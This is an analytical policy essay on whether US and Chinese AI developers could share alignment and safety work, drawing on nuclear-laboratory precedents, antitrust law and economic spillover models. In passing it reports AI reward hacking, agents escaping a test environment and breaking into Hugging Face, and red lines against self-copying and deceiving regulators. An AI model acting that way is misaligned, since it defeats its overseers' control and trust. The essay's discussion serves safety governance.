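Years of good behaviour can be weak evidence that a partner is dependable. Suppose an American company thinks its Chinese partner is equally likely to be dependable or to be an opportunist waiting for a more profitable chance to cheat. A dependable partner honours a routine contract in 95% of years, and an opportunist in 90%, since there is little to gain by breaking it. After five good years, the probability that the partner is dependable rises only from 50% to 57%. If breaking the contract were tempting enough that an opportunist would honour it in only 60% of years, five good years would raise the probability to 91%. A relationship therefore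 builds trust mainly when a partner could have gained by cheating and the other side could tell that it hadn't cheated.

Data on millions of Americans would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the temptation to misuse TikTok's data is strong. But the venture has published so little about its safeguards that behaving well does little to earn it trust. Outsiders would also struggle to find out if Alibaba broke its promise not to train on iPhone users' requests. Companies that download open weights may have no promise from the developer to check.

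US policy on TikTok changed without much new evidence that ByteDance was trustworthy. Gordon (2026) points out in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the deal looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years ago. In July, government lawyers concluded that federal agencies could use the app again, although an older law bans from government devices any app from ByteDance or a company it owns. Their conclusion depended on what "owned" means in that law, so it is little evidence of how ByteDance behaves. Masnick, Bode and Gellis, of the technology blog Techdirt, object that ByteDance still holds a 19.9% stake.

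Apple is the best example for those who think trade builds trust, though the Chinese authorities seem to be relying on control at least as much as on trust. Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive and now executive chairman, spent years cultivating the Chinese government, and the company now appears to have a permission that no other foreign company has. But the authorities took 17 months from the announcement of the partnership to register the service, and the phones come with a filter.

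The opposing view is that dependence creates suspicion, because a country that needs something from a rival worries about losing it. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade calms relations only while both sides expect it to continue, and that a state that depends on trade may become more aggressive if it fears being cut off. China's push to make its own chips fits this argument well, as does the American reaction to Chinese models. Officials and politicians paid more attention to these models as more companies adopted them, and some now fear that Beijing is using cheap models to make American businesses dependent.

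That fear is partly misplaced, since nobody in China can turn off a model running on an American server. A company could still rely on new versions that might stop arriving, or on a model with hidden flaws. The effect of dependence is also hard to separate from that of the distillation dispute, which worsened over the same months.

Commercial ties seem to restrain governments whether or not they trust each other. According to Reuters' sources, the administration was considering disclosure because tougher restrictions could anger industry or Beijing. TikTok likewise had millions of American users who didn't want to lose it. In terms of the earlier payoff tables, trade has lowered the payoff from conflict without much changing what either side believes about the other. A joint alignment project would have less of this protection, because it would have no customers to complain if a government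 shut it down.

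## Safety work that rivals can share without shared ownership

Some nuclear weapons laboratories have shared safety technology with rivals without owning any part of each other. Their experience is a useful guide to what AI developers could do if investment rules prevent them from owning stakes in each other.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Drawing on his article, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) says this one was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple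 enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

Ding argues more broadly that complicated safety technology is harder to share. An engineer can explain a simple lock in a conversation, but sharing a lock built deep into a warhead takes practical know-how that people mostly learn by working together. Working together would also let the visiting side see much of the warhead. Such sharing depends on scientists who already know and trust each other.

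China asked the United States for PALs but did not get them. Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, about PALs when he visited their test site. Agnew favoured sharing the technology but could not persuade the US government, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Ding's argument may explain the refusal, since American and Chinese weapons scientists barely knew each other at the time. Hecker suspects that China had received Russian help with PALs by 1994. If so, the refusal only delayed China's access to the technology, and the United States lost a chance to see how China protected its weapons.

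### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997, helped start a more ambitious exchange. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces it to a State Department request in July 1994. Hecker says its origin was less simple, because scientists from the two countries' laboratories had already been visiting each other for more than a decade.

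In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They found their hosts candid and eager to work together. Hecker learned only later that the academy had conducted a nuclear test that same week. The hosts may have been sincere about cooperation, but their openness had limits that the visitors could not see.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considers the best way to build trust. The State Department instead limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and securing nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Some of the work passed to Chinese civilian institutes, and the Americans lost their close ties with the weapons scientists. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a June 1998 demonstration in Beijing of a complete system for protecting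 and tracking nuclear material.

The programme ended the following year. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen warhead designs. China's foreign ministry denied that China had ever stolen nuclear secrets, according to the Arms Control Association. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still considers Lee's security violations egregious.

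The Cox Report also blamed the exchange itself, complaining that visits let Chinese scientists meet, and target, American ones outside official meetings. Di Capua (1999), who worked on arms control at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, quotes this complaint in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*. He replies that the laboratories recognised the danger from the beginning and took precautions, which the committee never discussed. Di Capua was defending his own programme, but the dates partly support him. The informant came forward two years before the first joint project, so the joint projects cannot have been the source of that information, though earlier visits could have been.

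A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah took a middle position. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons programme. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel urged the government to assess the scientific contacts separately, because they could be valuable for safety. Hecker says Congress and the government ignored this advice.

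Each side learned things outside the agreed subjects. Agnew took rock samples home from the Chinese test tunnels and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. Knowledge of the tunnels' depth and geology later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to AFSA's *Brief history US China nuclear diplomacy*. Hecker thinks the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories worked, including how they trained young scientists and checked computer models against experiments. This is a serious problem for confining a joint AI project to safety, since engineers would pick up the same sort of knowledge even if they discussed only deception in AI models.

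Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox Report had convinced too many people that the cooperation could not have been beneficial. The Chinese scientists felt strongly about the letter because many people in China had also read the accusations and concluded that their weapons pioneers had only copied others. Chinese AI researchers accused of distilling American models may feel much the same, and might want their own work acknowledged before joining a project.

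Some cooperation resumed, mostly with Chinese civilian institutes, while the weapons scientists largely stayed out of it. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

### Which AI topics rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine AI safety topics for four risks:

1. The work could make the most advanced AI systems more powerful.
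2. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The study assesses research on verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations against four risks, and rates the first two as easier to cooperate on. These ratings are reasoned judgements, not experimental results, and the study does not compare the benefits of each topic. It also does not separately rate interpretability (research into what happens inside a model) or training methods for alignment, so the table places both by applying the same four risks.

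| Work | How easy to share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Easy for common definitions, harder for full details | Definitions reveal little, but an account of a break-in can teach others how to do it |
| Verification tools | Fairly easy if developed in public | Checking a known claim adds little to a model's abilities |
| Evaluation methods | Easy for reliability and bias, hard for weapons and cyberattacks | Dangerous-capability tests can reveal secrets and ways to improve a model |
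| Interpretability | Fairly easy on open-weight models, hard on unreleased ones | Both sides can study a public model without sharing their own |
| Alignment training | Hard, except through publication | The same methods often make models more useful |

**Incident reports.** The two governments' incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. Developers could help by agreeing on a definition and a standard reporting form. Bucknall and colleagues expect such protocols to carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know.

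Full reports are harder to share. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that Chinese rules from 2025 require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents. Z.ai removed its public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and says it will publish future findings through state databases. A Chinese developer might therefore need official permission to send a foreign partner anything useful about a serious incident.

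**Verification tools** check a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An inspector who confirms the figure learns little about how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other fly over their territory using only certified sensors of a set resolution. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly developed methods for verifying nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control.

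Using verification tools is riskier than designing them, since an inspector in a data centre may learn how its security works. A partner could also hide a flaw in the tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools as open-source software, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. If that works, verification is the most promising topic on the list, because it reveals little and would make other agreements possible between developers who don't trust each other.

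**Evaluation methods.** To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best possible performance from it, and their techniques can also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A test of cyberattack skills also gives a developer that wants those skills a way to measure its progress. Tests of whether a model invents facts or gives biased answers are much less of a problem, so developers could share those freely and keep the weapons tests private.

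**Interpretability.** Two laboratories could study the same open-weight model and compare results without revealing anything about their own systems, though the findings might help both build better models. The choice of model could also cause trouble. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) describes a January paper in which scientists from Berkeley and Google DeepMind tried to extract information about politically censored subjects from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. Researchers who study lying usually have to train a model to lie first, but these models were already withholding information. The method is clever, but a Chinese company could hardly co-author the study.

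**Alignment training.** Developers have long trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bucknall and colleagues use it as an example of safety work that also improves performance. A better version would help both partners' products, probably the weaker partner's more.

Developers in both countries have a serious problem with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its makers did not want. OpenAI considers it a main reason why its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A June paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, which Colville quotes, calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Publishing is the obvious way to share solutions, especially since published research is exempt from most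 US export controls. But publishing also helps every other competitor, so a developer may keep its best methods to itself.

### What the two countries already agree on

Even when a topic is safe to share, both sides may not want to work on it. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns in 44 government and company documents. They labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major type of risk except privacy. The shared concerns included whether AI systems are reliable and whether users can understand them.

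These results are dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and President Trump has since rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which supplied many of the American passages. The sample also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers did not formally measure how consistently they labelled the documents. But if both studies are roughly right, tests of ordinary reliability would be a sensible place to start, because both countries care about reliability and such tests reveal little.

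Critics could fairly say that this approach favours the work that matters least if the programme never moves on to harder topics. Two laboratories could spend years perfecting a test for whether models invent facts while the danger came from agents that hide what they are doing. The nuclear laboratories had hoped to progress from securing material to the safety of the weapons, but they ran out of time.

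### Dialogues and commitments

Several unofficial dialogues already bring American and Chinese experts together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, produced a statement at Ditchley in England calling for coordinated action on AI risks. A later statement from Beijing set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. At a meeting in Venice, participants singled out verification as an area for joint research. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. A glossary is useful because negotiators who use "safety" or "incident" differently can sign the same text and expect different things.

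In February 2025, China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could take part in technical work. The association describes itself as a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Chinese companies have made safety promises of their own. Z.ai signed the international commitments that developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Seventeen companies were the first to sign a set of Chinese commitments organised by a government think tank. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies have signed commitments on AI agents through an industry alliance. These promises are voluntary, but US promises also have weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading US developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent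 audits or clear rules about who decides.

### How much safety work Chinese developers publish

Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier report by Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months. The roughly 60% rise in Concordia's 2026 figures came later. Neither figure measures the papers' quality, and much of the research may come from universities with no access to a developer's unreleased models.

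Companies have been slower to publish tests of their own products. Concordia found that five of ten leading developers had done so in the previous year. Publication looks rarer in a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for 31. Only nine of these models had results available by launch day.

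Both findings can be right. Concordia counts a company that published one set of results last year, even if it released dozens of other models without any. SemiAnalysis gives every release equal weight, so a minor variant counts as much as a flagship. It didn't produce a comparable figure for American companies, which have published safety reports for some of their major models. SemiAnalysis's most worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control for an advanced text model. The companies may have run such tests privately, but a foreign partner can't know whether they did.

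Another difficulty is that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, though the country has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count. Charities must accept government supervision and, by law, work under the Communist Party's leadership. This leaves most safety work to the government, universities and companies. An American laboratory looking for an independent Chinese partner would have few to choose from.

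### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published the results that August. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used ordinary online access, with some safeguards switched off for the tests, and needed neither the other's model weights nor shares in the other company.

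The exchange revealed weaknesses on both sides. Anthropic found that o3 generally behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A developer that runs only tests it designed around its own products can easily miss such differences.

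Fierce competitors can keep a narrow exception for safety work even during a commercial dispute. At about the time the two companies published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

American and Chinese developers do not appear to have tested each other's models by agreement, but researchers do test models across the border without one. Google DeepMind scientists studied Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, both of which they could download. In the other direction, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Concordia AI platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were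 improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating.

In a mutual test, each company could give the other access that outsiders do not have, such as a version of its model with the safeguards switched off. The Chinese company would need an exception to Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, and probably the US government's consent. A neutral laboratory could run both companies' tests instead. Each company would still have to trust the laboratory to keep its questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. Bucknall and colleagues cite early work on secure test environments that keep the questions private, which might reduce this problem.

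### The antitrust worry

Even American developers hesitate to make safety agreements with each other, partly because of competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses a private lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage it caused. Rivals that discuss release dates, prices or unreleased products may look like a cartel. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies now have less official guidance.

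Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price told the US Supreme Court that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement by AI developers to delay their releases because racing is dangerous could face the same objection.

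Joint research is much safer legally. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and partners that notify the authorities in time can limit their liability to actual damages. Testing a rival's released model and publishing the results should also be fairly safe, since it need not involve prices or future plans. The three-month testing rule in the earlier example is harder to defend because it restricts when customers can buy a product, so the developers would want advice from the authorities before signing.

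A US developer with a Chinese partner has to consider both countries' antitrust laws. US law can apply to foreign agreements that affect American markets, and China has its own anti-monopoly law. But an agreement would do less harm to competition if the two companies barely compete for the same customers, which may be the case when the US developer refuses to sell in China.

### Whether talks lead to shared work

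Sceptics say that a decade of such dialogues could produce many statements and no joint research. They have a good case so far, because the scientists who agreed on red lines in Beijing do not control the companies that might cross them, and no two developers have announced a joint test of those lines.

Some shared work already exists. American researchers have written more AI papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country, and Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been their largest foreign partner in AI safety papers since 2017. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to a 2024 scientific review of AI safety. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel that includes a Chinese nominee.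 Such reviews give negotiators a common account of the evidence, but they summarise existing research and do not carry out new experiments.

The nuclear exchange also suggests that talks can take a long time to produce projects. A Chinese delegation first visited Los Alamos in 1978, and the first joint projects began 19 years later. Through the visits in between, each side learned whom to call and what the other would discuss. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because AI developers are unlikely to have 19 years.

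The best reply to sceptics of the talks is that a statement can be useful without a joint laboratory if developers act on it separately. Bucknall and colleagues call pursuing an agreed goal separately "coordination", and doing the work together "collaboration". According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a Chinese expert committee has proposed cross-border evaluations and early warnings under the United Nations, but developers could start smaller. The Beijing statement says AI systems should not copy themselves without approval, so scientists from both countries could write a public test for that ability. An American and a Chinese developer could then each run the test on their own newest model and publish the score, without exchanging models, engineers or money. If no developer on either side will do even this, the sceptics are right about the talks.

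## How controls and distrust change the value of joint alignment investment

A developer that pays to write a public test of whether AI models can copy themselves gets only part of the benefit. The same is true of most alignment research, so developers tend to spend less on it than would be best for everyone. Joint funding can correct this, but only if the partners are allowed to share the results and expect each other to use them.

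### Why developers spend too little

Suppose a project on deception in AI models costs $10 million. Its results would save each of two developers $6 million in accidents and lawsuits, and would save the public another $30 million. Neither developer will fund it alone, because it would lose $4 million while its rival got the results for free. If they split the cost, each pays $5 million and gains $1 million overall. But they still don't count the public's $30 million, so they would turn down the same project if it cost $15 million, even though its results are worth $42 million in total.

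Askell and colleagues explain why the market leads companies to invest too little in safety. Companies have too little reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians hit by a car with faulty brakes. Customers could pay more for safety, but most cannot tell how safe a complicated AI model is. Racing makes the shortage worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing draws people and AI systems away from safety research and gives each generation of AI systems less time to help with that research before a more powerful generation replaces it.

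### What economists know about joint research

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives the standard analysis. Two identical firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research of amount x lowers a firm's cost per unit by x and its rival's by βx, where β is the spillover. The firms may choose their research separately, or jointly to maximise their combined profit, but they always compete for customers.

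A firm's research lowers its rival's costs, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. The rival's output changes in proportion to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the cost saving that spills over, so the two effects cancel out when β is 0.5. When β is higher, research helps the rival, and firms do more of it if they decide jointly than if they decide separately. The opposite is true when β is lower.

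In symbols, each firm's research is:

- (a − c)(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)] if they decide separately
- (a − c)(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²] if they decide jointly

Here a is the highest price any customer would pay, c is the starting cost per unit, b is how steeply the price falls as output rises, and γ is how quickly research becomes expensive. If bγ is 2, firms that set their research jointly do 78% more of it than firms that decide separately when the spillover is 0.8, and 40% less when it is 0.2.

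In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that the spillover parameter β depends on the type of research and on the contract. Basic research tends to spill over more than applied work, and β reaches 1 when partners fully share and use their results, as in an integrated laboratory.

López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, extend the analysis to rivals that own parts of each other. If two firms each hold 20% of the other without any control, each values a dollar of its rival's profit at 20 cents of its own. Each firm then has a reason to do research that helps the other, but both also compete less hard and sell less, which makes cutting costs less worthwhile. With two firms and a straight-line demand curve, research rises if the spillover is above one third and falls if it is below. This threshold can't be compared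 directly with 0.5, because firms in their main model choose research and output at the same time.

With n firms, the threshold is 1/(n + 1), so stakes are less likely to encourage research in an industry with few competitors, like frontier AI. López and Vives cite an estimate that average spillovers across industries are about 0.4 to 0.5, with wide variation. The evidence they review on ownership is mixed. One study of US public companies found that shared ownership was associated with more patents per dollar of research, while another linked it to low investment. Both studies concern large funds that own shares in several competitors, not two rivals that own shares in each other.

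### Where the assumptions fail

US and Chinese developers are far from identical, since the American ones are ahead and have much more private money. Spillovers also differ by direction, because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights and leading American ones mostly do not. Both economic models assume that partners can rely on their agreement, but either government can end it. The economic models also assume that research only lowers costs, that it cannot make a rival more dangerous, and that nobody outside the market cares which firm becomes stronger.

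One of the failures favors joint research, because an American developer that refuses to sell in China competes with a Chinese one only in other countries. If two firms did not compete at all, research by one could not hurt the other's sales, so deciding on research jointly would increase it whenever spillovers were above zero. López and Vives find the same for stakes between firms whose products are unrelated. On commercial grounds alone, a US–Chinese pair might therefore suit joint research better than two American developers, although the pair faces difficulties from the law and security fears.

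### A simple model of what sharing adds

An illustrative calculation can include both. Suppose that an American developer is deciding whether to share its alignment research with a Chinese partner. Compared with working alone, sharing adds:

A × t × q − L × t − K

- A is the benefit to the American developer of its partner's systems being safer.
- t is the share of results that export, investment and data rules let it transfer.
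- q is the probability that the partner applies them.
- L is the harm from capability leakage if it transfers everything.
- K is the cost of lawyers and monitoring.

Trust is the main factor in q, but not the only one. An honest partner may lack the staff to apply a method. A method that makes a better product may be applied even by a dishonest partner. The table uses hypothetical values of A = 60, L = 20 and K = 10, in millions of dollars.

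| Situation | t | q | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer, trusted partner | 1 | 0.9 | 54 − 20 − 10 = +24 |
| Legal limits only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 21.6 − 8 − 10 = +3.6 |
| Distrust only | 1 | 0.5 | 30 − 20 − 10 = 0 |
| Legal limits and distrust | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 − 8 − 10 = −6 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 24 if the developer can transfer everything, but only 9.6 if it can transfer 40%. Building trust is therefore worth less while the rules are strict, and loosening the rules is worth less while the partners distrust each other.

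Sharing breaks even when q equals L/A + K/(A × t). The break-even q is 0.5 if the developer can transfer everything (t = 1) and 0.75 if it can transfer 40% (t = 0.4). At t = 0.2 it would be 1.17, and since q can't exceed 1, no amount of trust is enough. In the earlier example of government interference, a partner that was 90% likely to want to comply was only 63% likely to do so. That is high enough to justify sharing at t = 1, but not at t = 0.4.

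The product of t and q is roughly the spillover in the economic models. It is 0.9 in the first row of the table, well above both thresholds, and 0.2 in the last, below both. If the partners compete for customers, strict rules and distrust could therefore cause a cross-shareholding to discourage research instead of encouraging it.

These calculations assume that the rules block equal shares of useful results and leakage. A more targeted rule might block 60% of the results but 90% of the leakage. Sharing would then break even at q = 0.5, as it does with no limits. The US Treasury's proposed investment ban is not targeted this way.

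People can also disagree about the inputs. A US official who worries about military use might put L at 60, and sharing would then lose money even with a perfectly reliable partner. The Chinese developer would probably find sharing more attractive than the American one would, because it has fewer secrets to lose and more to fear from the other side's more powerful systems. It might therefore be willing to pay a larger share of the costs.

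### Publication and equity

Open publication has almost no legal or monitoring costs. With K at zero, publication breaks even at q = 1/3, however much of the work the developer publishes. If the developer publishes everything and q is 0.5, publication is worth 10. A private joint project limited to 40% of the results would be worth 6, even if the partner were certain to apply them.

This comparison somewhat overstates the case for publication, which also helps other competitors. If that help raised L from 20 to 30, publication would break even at q = 0.5. The figures also leave out an advantage of joint work, which is that engineers who develop a method together are more likely to use it. With full transfer and the same leakage, a joint project would have to raise q by about 0.17 to justify its extra cost of 10. The model also leaves out what the American developer learns from its partner,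 which could be worth a good deal if the partner has strong researchers.

A stake in the partner could raise q if it came with information rights, because the investor could see whether the partner was applying the results. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would be worth 12 at t = 1 but only 4.8 at t = 0.4. If the stake added 8 to K in legal reviews and compliance, it would bring a net gain at t = 1 and a net loss at t = 0.4. A passive stake would avoid much of this cost but give the investor much less information. A research contract with inspection rights might give the developer the same information as a stake with information rights, without any shares.

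In the 2013 race model, inside information also made developers take more risks when it showed that the race was close. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that such information can also have the opposite effect, when it shows that the rivals are far apart. Inspection rights should therefore cover how the partner uses the shared methods and little else.

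### How much safety work leaks

Nobody has a good measure of L, but it may be large, because companies cannot make full use of systems they cannot control. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capabilities, since unsafe systems are hard to use for automated research. If so, solving those problems would remove that constraint on capabilities.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence on how safety relates to capability. The paper combines the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. It then measures how strongly each safety test correlates with that score. A high positive correlation means that more capable models also look safer on the test, and a negative one means that they look less safe.

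| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting human-written prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
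| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely followed general capability. By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues therefore warn of safetywashing, in which developers present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

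These correlations compare finished models, so they show that capable models do well on certain safety tests. They do not show that safety research made the models capable, so they do not measure capability leakage. They are better evidence about A, because if a problem shrinks as models grow, the partner's next model will probably have less of it anyway, and joint research on it adds little. Sycophancy is a better candidate for joint funding because it got worse as models improved. The models in the study are now old, and Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, one of the more likely subjects for a joint project.

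A direct test of leakage would apply a safety method to an open-weight model and measure both safety and capability before and after. Some later work on AI agents comes closer to this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of other researchers' results, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by more than general improvements in capability would predict, and that gains in capability and safety were only partly correlated. These results are encouraging because they suggest that developers can improve safety without adding much capability.

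The balance may change as AI systems do more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that automation will speed up both capabilities and safety research, but perhaps safety less, because it is harder to measure. Sharing tools that automate alignment research could then reveal more about capabilities than sharing the research itself. Sharing forecasting research may carry a similar risk. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that studying when new capabilities emerge would help developers produce them.

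A partner is most likely to apply the results that improve its products, and those are also the results most likely to leak capability. Suppose one method makes a model both more useful and safer, so q is 0.95 and L is 40. With full transfer, sharing it is worth 57 − 40 − 10 = 7. Another method only makes the model safer, so q is 0.5 and L is 5, and sharing it is worth 30 − 5 − 10 = 15. The second method is better to share, even though the partner may well ignore it.

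Alignment research can also do harm without making anyone's model more powerful. A model that reliably obeys its user will also obey a criminal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that whether alignment work raises the risk of misuse is an open empirical question, and suggests robustness research as a way to reduce the conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could become tools for censors, though it does not call for an end to alignment research. This is a problem for an American developer with a Chinese partner, because a method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb might also stop it from discussing a banned protest. If this worry raised L from 20 to 30, the break-even q with full transfer would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

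Leakage can even be useful as something to trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it holds only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

### A tax on cooperation

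One proposal would let developers share resources freely and charge them for the danger this creates. It builds on the race model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which a catastrophe harms every developer equally, whoever causes it. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and losing 0, and that whoever deploys first has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that reduces each developer's payoff by D. A developer that deploys first can expect 70 − 0.3D. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.3D. Deploying first is better by 70 however large D is, so both developers still race at D = 1,000, even though both expect to lose heavily.

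Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". Making developers liable for catastrophes they cause, or making the winner share the prize, could eliminate the region. But nobody has the authority to impose either remedy on both American and Chinese developers.

*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* therefore proposes a voluntary matchmaker to pair AI laboratories that could gain from sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries. Because such deals speed up the race, the matchmaker would charge a fee on each one equal to the expected damage. If a deal raised the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the fee would be $100 million. The money would pay for alignment research until deployment was safe enough to close the suicide region. If laboratories dealt directly to avoid the fee, the matchmaker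 would exclude them from later deals.

In the case the scheme is designed for, doubling the fee income cuts the time needed by only about 29%. A more serious problem is that some of the fund's spending may leak into capability research. Suppose safety methods are on course to be ready 12 months after dangerous systems arrive. Each $100 million of pure safety research would bring the methods forward by three months, and each $100 million of pure capability research would bring the dangerous systems forward by five. If 20% of the fund's spending leaks, each $100 million closes the gap by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 months, so about $860 million would close it. If 50% leaks, each $100 million widens the gap by a month.

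These figures are a simplified illustration, but the proposal proves a similar result for its own model. Above a certain level of leakage, no amount of extra funding can make the scheme work. In a stricter version of the calculation, any leakage makes a large enough fund counterproductive, because capability speeds up in proportion to spending while safety knowledge accumulates more slowly.

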